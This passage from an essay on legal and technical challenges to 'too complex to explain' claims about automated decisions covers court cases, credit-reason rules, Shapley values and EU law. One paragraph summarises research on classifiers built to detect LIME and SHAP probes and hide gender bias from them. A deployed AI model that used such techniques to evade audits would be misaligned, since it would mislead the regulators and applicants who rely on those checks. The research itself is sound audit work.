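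But a person still supplies the answers. De Liban found that an assessor had recorded no foot problems for an amputee, and he said that people whose condition had not changed received wildly different scores. Fries replied that studies suggest this rarely happens, and Bolster-Foucault and Holyoke also describe the assessments as highly reliable. Even if they are right, an error in the formula is repeated for everyone it scores. The software left out diabetes for the whole state, whereas a nurse who forgot about it would have harmed only her own clients.

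The agencies' best argument for a formula is that it is more even-handed than a nurse because it applies fixed criteria to everybody. But this also weakens their claim that they cannot explain their decisions, since an agency can publish fixed criteria and quote them in a letter much more easily than it can write down a nurse's impression of a person.

Agencies still cite consistency as a reason for using assessment tools. In March 2026, Arizona's Medicaid agency, AHCCCS, renewed an emergency rule on the tool it uses to assess how much home care people need. Its *Notice of Emergency Rulemaking (Renewal)* (2026) gives greater uniformity as one of the reasons. The rule also names tasks that count towards a person's hours and limits certain training for children aged three and over to 14 hours a week, so parents can at least look those up. Arkansas has proposed moving partly in the other direction.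 For a separate personal care programme, the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* would drop the single assessment tool and the contractor that runs it, and have registered nurses do the assessments again.

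## Criminal trials and company lawsuits over hidden programs

The judge in Houston did not require the vendor to reveal its secrets, and the judges in The Hague ruled without seeing the risk model. Courts can also order an operator to disclose a program without making it public.

### How a court looks inside a program

In American civil lawsuits, the federal rules let one side demand information in discovery if it is relevant to a claim or defence and producing it wouldn't take more effort than the case justifies. The side that wants the information must first show that it is relevant, and the side that refuses must then show that it isn't or that the burden would be too great. Neither requirement depends on whether the material is easy to understand.

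Judges deal with secrecy through protective orders, which let named lawyers and experts see the material, forbid them to use it for anything but the case, and set penalties for leaks. With software, the other side's expert often examines the *source code* (the instructions as the programmers wrote them) on a computer with no network connection, then files a report under seal. The court can learn whether the program has a fault without any competitor seeing how it works.

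Discovery is a good test of a company's claim that its system is too complex to explain. A customer has no means of contradicting that claim, but in a lawsuit the company's engineers have to answer questions under oath, and an expert for the other side can try to explain what they could not. But discovery is slow and expensive, it covers only what bears on the legal claim, and many cases settle before it is complete.

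### Eric Loomis's risk score

Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to 11 years, six of them in confinement.

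Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check the scores because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS at the time, kept how it weighted the factors a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin let the sentence stand in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as the entry that police had arrested him 12 times. It added that he could use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong, and that the sentencing judge had seen the same report he had. The judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

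The point about checking the answers is weak. Checking would help a defendant whose file contained a typing mistake, but not one whose score was wrong because of a fault in the program, as Ethel Jacobs's result was in Arkansas. A score is also no more reliable because the judge knows as little about it as the defendant does. David Thompson, an expert for Loomis, testified that the court did not even know which state's population the software had compared Loomis with.

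The justices did limit how judges may use the scores. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), a judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Each report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that

- the company has used its ownership of the method to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors;
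- the software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- some studies have asked whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risks;
- such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.

These warnings advise judges to be sceptical but don't specify how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

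Nobody inspected the program for Loomis's appeal, so the case produced no finding about how it worked. The obstacle was secrecy, which a protective order could have overcome.

### New York's DNA program

Courts have been more willing to allow scrutiny of programs that analyse DNA. A laboratory can directly compare a clean sample from one person with a suspect's DNA. A trace left by several people is harder to interpret because their genetic variants overlap, some go undetected, and contamination may add others. Software for such mixtures calculates a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the laboratory's readings would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had.

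New York City's medical examiner wrote its own DNA analysis program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and withheld the source code as proprietary. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, let a defence expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, examine the code under a protective order. Adams found that the program left a DNA location out of its calculation when the variants seen there together made up at least 97 per cent of those in the population, a step the laboratory had not disclosed. Caproni unsealed the code in 2017 at ProPublica's request.

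The undisclosed step, like the missing diabetes rule in Arkansas, takes one sentence to explain. Defence lawyers could not ask about it because they did not know it existed. Because of this step, the laboratory's validation studies had tested a somewhat different method from the one in the code.

It is less clear how much harm the step did. Omitting a location can make the evidence against a suspect look stronger or weaker, and the laboratory said the effect was small. The laboratory had already moved to another program at the start of 2017, before the code became public, although judges in New Jersey later wrote that the review had shown FST to be unreliable and that it "had to be eliminated".

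### Corey Pickett and TrueAllele

The New Jersey judges were deciding whether Corey Pickett could have the source code of a similar program, TrueAllele. In April 2017 two men fired into a group in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Pickett nearby. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to a ski mask but could not handle the traces on the guns, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, the Pittsburgh company that owns TrueAllele. TrueAllele also linked him to a revolver.

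No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted it. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code, which no one had independently reviewed.

Perlin gave several reasons for refusing. He said that the code was valuable to competitors, since at least ten other groups had developed similar software, and that more than thirty validation studies and publications made reading it unnecessary. The code also had about 170,000 lines of dense mathematics, and he estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish.

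That estimate is the closest any vendor in these DNA and sentencing cases came to arguing that its program was too complex, and it is about how long a review would take. Perlin also described the code as step-by-step instructions that people can read. A reviewer doesn't have to read a program from start to finish at a constant speed, either. Adams, whom Pickett's lawyers had also hired, wanted to run the code, which would have let him test the parts that mattered.

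Cybergenetics offered an inspection, but on terms that would have prevented this. An expert could view the code only at a time and place the company chose, under video surveillance, and could take notes only by hand. Any breach would bring an automatic $1 million fine. The defence proposed that its expert use a computer supplied by the company, with the software needed for the work, and copy relevant lines into a sealed report. Both proposals excluded anyone who worked on competing products. The two sides negotiated for months without agreeing, and in June 2020 the trial judge refused the defence's request.

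In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision. The judges accepted that the code was a trade secret and held that a protective order could keep it safe. A defendant who wants access to such code must first show a particular need. The trial judge then considers whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and anything else special to the case. The penalties the judges had in mind for leaks range from professional discipline to criminal contempt, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey appellate court holds defendant entitled source code novel probabilistic genotyping*.

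The state reasonably argued that validation studies were enough. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and see whether the program identifies them, much as an outcome audit checks a hospital's risk score against patients' illnesses. Courts elsewhere had accepted TrueAllele without an independent review of its code. The judges answered that none of the studies independently tested whether the code carried out the published method. The advocacy group Upturn added that the version used on Pickett's evidence was newer than every study the state had cited. The judges seem right, since FST had also passed validation studies that did not match its code.

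The ruling decided only that the defence could examine TrueAllele's code. The judges identified no fault in the program and relied on what reviewers had found in others. In an earlier case, New Jersey's Supreme Court had ordered the maker of the Alcotest breathalyser to disclose its code, and the review found two errors that affected how prosecutors had used the results. The judges also wrote that analysts had found misleading errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, after its developers had to disclose its code in 2015. Within two weeks of the ruling, STRmix (2021) said in a statement that several briefs in Pickett's case had made incorrect claims about its software.

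### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Customers have also sued companies over hidden programs. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went to a nursing facility to recover. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuit blames nH Predict, as Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The program estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with about six million earlier patients.

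According to the complaint over nH Predict, about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Headline writers often call this a 90 per cent error rate. The figure does not show how often the program is wrong, because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but kept two that rest on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say the program made them instead. The dispute is therefore mainly about who decided, which limited what the plaintiffs could demand to see.

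UnitedHealth Group objected to the plaintiffs' discovery requests on grounds of relevance and burden in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It said, for example, that older records would include health information about other insurers' customers, which it would have to remove. It wrote that documents it had already produced explained what the nH Predict program was, what its inputs were and how staff used it, and it did not argue that nobody could explain the program. The company said that care coordinators use the program's estimates to plan a patient's discharge and schedule reviews, and that only physicians can deny coverage.

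Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on 9 March 2026. The table gives the main points of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth had to produce | It did not have to produce |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Documents on how it works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions; the developers' names | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
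| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and the members' names | |
| Investigations | Records of government investigations into its use of AI on claims for care after hospital | Records of internal investigations into other algorithms |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth, which runs the program, to handle such claims, and on projected savings | The companies' general value, revenue and profits |
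| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records of care coordinators and medical directors; the names of those who decided on 300 patients | Discipline records of all naviHealth employees |

Elkins explained briefly that she exempted the source code, rules and data because the plaintiffs had not persuaded her that these were relevant to a claim about the contract. She did not rule that they were too secret to disclose or too complex to be useful. The code might well have been relevant if the surviving claims had been that the predictions were wrong. As things stand, the plaintiffs can learn what the program was for and how managers expected staff to treat it, but they cannot recalculate Lokken's 19 days.

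A few weeks later, UnitedHealth asked for another month to comply, citing the volume and complexity of records going back nearly nine years, according to *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim, denial documents* (Hilton, 2026). It was referring to the work of collecting files, not to nH Predict's reasoning. Elkins granted the extension, which the plaintiffs did not oppose.

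Since then the two sides have argued mostly about money. The plaintiffs say they overpaid for their insurance, because a policy under which a program decides is worth less than the one they were promised. According to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), UnitedHealth told them in May that it would invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages based on prices that companies have filed with a regulator. They objected that this defence came far too late. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that Elkins allowed it on 1 September and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October.

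The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may be postponed, because in September Elkins also asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict denied anyone's care.

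Similar lawsuits are at about the same stage. In the case against Humana, which also used nH Predict, the *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the parties until April 2027 to argue whether the plaintiffs can represent a class. Patients are suing Cigna over a different system, which allegedly let its doctors reject claims in batches at about one a second. The *Minute Order* (2026) in that case allows expert discovery until late March 2027.

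### Where Facebook kept its users' data

Facebook made the clearest claim of complexity in a company lawsuit, about how it stored data. Users sued in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data about millions of people. The court ordered Facebook to hand over the data it held about the users named in the lawsuit. Facebook provided mostly what any user could already download and argued that the rest was outside the scope of the case.

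In March 2022 Daniel Garrie, a court-appointed expert managing the dispute, asked two Facebook engineers where the rest of the data was. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, said he did not believe any single person could answer. He said finding out would take a significant team effort, because Facebook's engineers wrote few design documents and the code often served as its own documentation. The Intercept published the exchange that September. The company replied that its systems were sophisticated and that it should surprise nobody if a single engineer didn't know where everything was.

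That reply is partly fair, since no single engineer knows every part of an airliner either. But an aircraft maker keeps drawings, and Zarashaw's testimony suggests that Facebook had not kept the equivalent. He also said that a team could find the answer, so the system could be understood, but the company had not taken the trouble to document it.

In February 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria ordered Facebook and its law firm, Gibson Dunn, to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers about $925,000. He found that Facebook and Gibson Dunn had used delay and frivolous arguments to make the case unfairly difficult and expensive, including in the dispute over the named users' data. The sanction was for their conduct in the lawsuit, not for the design of Facebook's systems. Facebook had already agreed to settle the case for $725 million.

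### The arguments operators actually made

| System | Main reasons for keeping it closed | Any claim of complexity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Trade secret | None | No inspection; warnings to judges |
| New York's FST | Proprietary code | None reported | An expert found an undisclosed step |
| TrueAllele | Trade secret; validation studies were enough | The code would take 8.5 years to read | Access under a protective order |
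| nH Predict | Relevance and burden | Only about collecting old records | Documents, but no source code |
| Facebook's data stores | Relevance and burden | No one person knew where the data was | Sanctions and a settlement |

Operators in all five of these disputes made arguments besides complexity. When they did cite complexity, they meant that finding, collecting or reading something would take a long time. Judges can handle that like any other burden, by narrowing the request or extending the deadline. Elkins, for example, asked for the names of staff who had made decisions about 300 patients rather than about every patient.

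Two well-known disputes over newer systems also centered on other arguments. In May 2025 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let Derek Mobley notify other job applicants aged 40 and over of his age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications. Workday objected that there might be hundreds of millions of them, but Lin held that the group's size was no reason to refuse. When The New York Times and other publishers demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations in their copyright lawsuit, OpenAI objected mainly that this would invade users' privacy and that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand them over with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

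These cases do not prove that the operators could have explained their systems. Lawyers choose objections that the discovery rules allow, such as burden, relevance and trade secrets. A company that could not explain its model might still object that disclosure would be too burdensome.

Claiming that the programs were too complex to explain would also have hurt some of these operators' cases. If UnitedHealth had told the court that nobody could explain nH Predict, it would have had to say why it gave the program to about 2,000 care coordinators. Prosecutors in New Jersey needed a judge to find that scientists generally accepted TrueAllele, so they could hardly have argued that no scientist could understand it.

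## Credit and data protection rules that require reasons

Since 1976, applicants refused credit in the United States have been entitled to the specific reasons without having to sue. Congress added this right to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which it had passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating against women. The European Union gives people a broader right to have automated decisions explained, but they have to ask. Neither law makes an exception for complex systems.

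### What American lenders must tell applicants

A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, the adverse action notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The lender cannot just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Saying that the model is too complex to explain is even less informative, so it can hardly satisfy the rule.

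According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender must choose the reasons from the factors its system actually scored and may not leave out a principal one. It must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. But it does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

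Ana's bank could therefore comply in two lines, by naming her debts and missed payments. It would not have to explain how its 800 trees produced the decision, or tell her that $1,000 less debt would have changed the result.

### The withdrawn circulars

In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, considered lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to accurately identify why they had refused someone. The bureau concluded that these lenders still had to give specific reasons, and could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from doing so. It added that methods for explaining a model afterwards only approximate the model, so lenders had to be able to check that the approximation was accurate.

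A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the bureau's sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons. Lenders could not tick the nearest box if the real reason was not listed. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

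The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies. It added that it was cutting back enforcement and so needed less guidance, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. The bureau also said that much of its past guidance was inconsistent with the statutes, but did not name these two circulars. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

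Lenders' duties did not change, because they come from ECOA and Regulation B. Part of the warning about checklists also remains in an appendix to Regulation B, under which ticking the closest reason is not enough if the lender did not use that factor. Lenders have lost a clear official statement that the duty covers opaque models, and they face a less active regulator. Other federal agencies and the states can still enforce the law, and applicants can sue for damages.

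### The April 2026 rule

The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. According to the National Consumer Law Center's analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the section on adverse action notices is unchanged. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and makes it very hard for commercial lenders to run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It also ends liability under Regulation B for *disparate impact*, the change that matters most for complex models.

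Under the old rule, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately hurt a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not meet as well. Under the new rule, a neutral criterion counts as discrimination only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people. That intention is difficult to show for a learned model because nobody chose its weights.

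This leaves applicants with individual reasons but gives lenders less cause to audit outcomes. Such an audit can reveal a disparity that individual reasons would hide, as one did for American hospitals' risk scores.

Disparate-impact claims remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and for other loans under some state laws. In July 2025, for example, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included bias against Black and Hispanic applicants in its AI underwriting.

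Two nonprofits and two consultancies that test lending models for bias sued the bureau on 27 May 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that regulators had for fifty years read ECOA as covering disparate impact, that the bureau did not properly analyze costs, and that 32 days was too short for public comment. It also warns that automated models can "bake in" past discrimination. The bureau says the best reading of ECOA's text does not include disparate impact. Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that they will finish filing their arguments on 12 January 2027 and that the court has not scheduled a hearing. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it remains in force.

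### How lenders find the reasons

Lenders usually give reasons as *reason codes*, short standard statements such as "balances too high compared with credit limits". On a traditional scorecard, each entry in the file earns points, and the lender looks for the entries where the applicant lost the most points.

How many points an applicant lost on each factor depends on whom the lender compares her with. The commentary on Regulation B lets the lender compare her with all applicants or with those who only just passed, or use any other method that gives similar results. Both comparisons describe the scorecard accurately, but they can rank her shortfalls differently. Suppose she earned 10 points for her debts and 20 for her payment record. If all applicants average 30 and 35, she fell short by 20 on debts and 15 on payments, so debts come first. If those who only just passed average 22 and 34,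 she fell short by 12 and 14, so payments come first.

Complex models add a further difficulty, because their factors interact. Suppose a model calculates risk from three facts, each worth 1 if true and 0 if not:

risk = 2A + B + 4BC

An applicant has missed a payment (A), has high card balances (B) and has just changed jobs (C). High balances are only slightly risky by themselves but much riskier for someone who has just changed jobs. With all three factors, her risk is 7. The lender could calculate each factor's contribution in several ways.

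| Method | Missed payment (A) | High balances (B) | New job (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one factor from her file | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Add one factor to a clean file | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | 2 |

High balances rank first if the lender removes factors one at a time, because removing the balances also removes their interaction with the new job. If the lender instead adds each factor alone, no factors interact and the missed payment ranks first.

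*Shapley values* are a compromise that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings. The lender adds the factors to a clean file in every possible order, notes how much each one raises the risk each time, and takes the average for each factor. High balances add 5 in the three orders where the new job comes before them and 1 in the other three, so their average is 3. The Shapley values always add up to the whole risk, which is 7 here, while the figures from the other two methods add up to 11 and 3. They do so because the method splits the 4 points from the interaction equally between high balances and the new job. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model makes it correct.

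The choice can matter to the applicant. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk of 4 or more. Her risk would still be 5 without the missed payment, but it would fall to 2 if she paid down her cards. A notice that put the missed payment first would cite a factor the model used, yet fixing that factor would not have got her the loan.

If the model had no interactions, all three methods would give the same figures. This is an advantage of additive models like the one the Duke team entered in FICO's challenge, although the lender still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with.

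The calculation is harder for real models. With hundreds of inputs, there are too many possible orders to try them all, so tools such as SHAP use shortcuts or samples. A model also can't simply run with an entry missing, so the tool has to replace it, often with values from other applicants. This can create combinations that no real person could have, such as no credit cards and a large card balance.

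Lenders also have to turn hundreds of inputs into a few reason codes. Suppose three measures of late payment each lower an applicant's score by 8 points and her debts lower it by 15. The lender would list debts first if it ranked every input separately, but late payment first if it grouped the three measures under one code, for a total of 24 points.

### Tests of the explanation tools

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on four datasets, one of them a set of German credit records, and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into this problem and had no principled way to resolve it. Many picked the method they preferred.

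FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, and Stanford researchers tested commercial tools from seven companies on credit models and published the first results in 2022. One of the companies, SolasAI, is now a plaintiff in the lawsuit over Regulation B. To judge a tool, the researchers changed the inputs it had identified and checked whether the applicant's predicted risk fell more than when they changed randomly chosen inputs. Some tools passed such tests even on complex models, but no tool was best at every task, and the results depended on how people used the tools.

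These findings are compatible because two tools can identify different inputs that both matter, particularly when the inputs measure nearly the same thing. A lender with a complex model can therefore probably find true reasons for its refusals, which undermines the claim that it cannot explain them. It is less likely to find one list of reasons that every sound method would produce.

### What a regulator should ask about a complex model

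A regulator can't read hundreds of trees either, so she has to decide which summary of the model to request. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, studied this choice mathematically and then with lending data. In their theory, the regulator sees only a surrogate model, a short linear formula based on a few chosen inputs. She can require particular weights in that formula, but the lender can set the rest of the model as it likes.

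In one example from Blattner and colleagues, having a credit line secured on a home is a good sign in normal times but a bad sign in a recession. The lender cares about average profits, while the regulator worries about recessions. A summary of how the model treats past defaults might capture most of its behaviour without showing how it treats these credit lines. Blattner and colleagues conclude that the regulator should ask about the inputs on which her aims and the lender's differ, even if other inputs would summarise the model better.

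They also worked out when it pays to ban complex models outright. Call the lender's ideal model L and the regulator's ideal model R. If both approaches use the same few inputs, allowing complexity and checking a summary is better for the regulator when

error left after summarising (L − R) < error left after summarising R.

A regulator who bans complex models gives up every part of her own ideal model that a short formula cannot express. If she allows them, her only loss comes from the part of her disagreement with the lender that a summary of the lender's model fails to capture. When the two broadly agree, that part is small and a ban does more harm than good. A ban can be worthwhile if the lender's aims differ greatly from hers in ways that are hard to summarise.

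To test this, they used the credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for each person. They trained boosted trees on 80 per cent of the files and tested them on the rest, approving anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 per cent. In the first test, the regulator wanted a smaller gap in approval rates between white and ethnic minority applicants. The table shows this gap and the average squared error of the predictions.

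| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, constrained on the five inputs that best explain repayment | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, constrained on five inputs linked to minority status | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Simple five-input formula, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple five-input formula, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

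With the right constraint, the complex model was more accurate than either simple formula and had almost no approval gap. This result is a good argument against banning complexity, but it does not show that a lender needs a black box. The simple alternative was a linear formula with five inputs, and Blattner and colleagues did not test a stronger readable model, such as the explainable boosting machine.

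The study's second test concerned a regulator who cared only about a recession. She again did better with the constrained complex models than with the simple ones. The benefit to the lender is less clear. With the study's weights for good and bad times, the lender's average error comes to about 0.131 under the targeted constraint, which is lower than the 0.142 from the simple formula the regulator would choose but higher than the 0.123 from the simple formula the lender would choose.

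The theory also requires the regulator to know the data well enough to work out her own ideal model, which is a lot to expect. The explanation goes to her, so Ana would still need a separate one. The first test assumes that the regulator objects to unequal approval rates even when nobody intended them, but the CFPB no longer considers unintended disparities grounds for a claim under ECOA.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

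The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. That person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and can contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to sign or end a contract.

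*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) is the leading case on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman, referred to as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too poor. When she asked why, the agency told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit.

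An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had sent CK nothing more. She went to court again. An expert appointed by the judges thought she should receive the data used, the formula, the value she had scored on each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. He also thought she should get a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check whether the agency had treated her the same way as other people.

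The CJEU took a different approach in February 2025, holding that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and clear enough for her to understand and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard. The judges added that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a company of its duty to explain. They suggested that telling someone how much different data would have changed the result could be enough.

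The expert had listed what a statistician would need to verify the score, while the judges focused on what a customer would need to understand it. By the judges' standard, a printout of the 800 paths through the trees would not adequately explain the score to Ana, but a counterfactual explanation might.

The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges ruled that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. They therefore found the GDPR incompatible with an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, calls this a first step, because consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weighs their data.

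### Putting a formula into legal terms

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, had reached a similar conclusion about public bodies in 2019. The education ministry had used a program to assign thousands of teachers to schools. Some received posts far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got places they had wanted, and nobody could tell them why.

The judges accepted the use of a program, which they thought suited to large numbers of routine decisions. But in April 2019 they ruled that a technical formula must come with an explanation that translates it into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens can read the rule and judges can review it. In further rulings that December, they held that software companies could not use confidentiality to prevent such an explanation, since they had chosen to supply a public body.

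A list of principal reasons does not meet this standard. A teacher could learn that her ranking and her choice of province had counted most and still not know whether the program had followed the law on the order of assignments. The standard suits programs written to apply an existing legal rule. A learned model may not be based on such a rule, and a public body that used such a model might be unable to comply.

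### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, the article also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. The affected person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that they include assessing people's creditworthiness.

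Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law that the EU published in July postponed other parts of the Act, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the general start date did not move. Still, it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before 2 December 2027, because Article 86 depends on the rules that classify these uses as high-risk, and the text from the Council of the EU (2026) delays those rules until that date.

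The same text generally exempts high-risk systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that kept its old credit model might therefore avoid Article 86 for years, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

### How the two approaches compare

| | US credit law | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
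|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Refusals of credit and similar decisions, by a person or a machine | Serious decisions by a machine alone | Serious decisions based on a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides |
| How people get an explanation | In the notice, or by asking after it | By asking | By asking |
| What they get | The specific principal reasons | The procedure and principles applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

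The American duty covers far fewer kinds of decision than the European right, but it requires a lender to notify every applicant it refuses. This gives the lender a strong incentive to work out how it will find reasons before it starts using a model. The European right can require a fuller explanation, but it depends on people knowing that they can ask, and CK was still in court more than five years after winning her first ruling.

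European law also handles secrecy better, because an authority or court can see the protected information and compare it with what the company told the customer. An American applicant who doubts her notice usually has to complain to a regulator or sue the lender, and the main federal regulator is cutting back.

### Reasons that are tidy and false

A law that requires short reasons may lead companies to give tidy but false ones. Dun & Bradstreet's answer to CK was short and easy to understand, but it indicated good credit when the result used to decide her case was the opposite. The CJEU ruled that the agency must explain how it reached the result it actually used.

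A company could also mislead people on purpose. Tools like LIME and SHAP run a model on many artificial cases, made by changing entries in a file, to see how its output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that detected these cases and gave unbiased results for them. One, tested on German credit records, classified real applicants by gender alone, yet LIME's explanations pointed to a harmless factor instead, and SHAP's often did too.

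A lender can try several accepted methods of explaining a decision and choose the one whose reasons are least embarrassing or least likely to prompt a complaint. Every reason it gives might be true, even though the list as a whole misrepresents the model.

This objection is a good reason to check the explanations companies give, but not to let them give none. American and European law both require the actual reasons, so companies break the law if they give a false explanation or none at all. A specific explanation is also easier to challenge than a refusal to explain. An applicant whose notice cites missed payments can produce her bank statements, and the Vienna court noticed a problem because a very good score did not fit with a refusal over €10 a month. If the agency had told CK only that its assessment was too complex to explain, she could not have shown the judges this contradiction.

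## How to test a claim that a decision is too complex to explain

Testing a complexity claim takes time and money, so it helps to know beforehand how likely the claim is to be false. Nobody seems to have counted how many such claims are false, but economists have long studied the similar question of what a buyer should conclude when a seller keeps quiet.

### Why silence usually looks bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will normally do so, because buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the example of students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, people will assume that the rest average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing theirs. The remaining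 students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal their grades too, and this continues until nobody gains by hiding. If operators were in the same position, any operator with a respectable explanation would give it.

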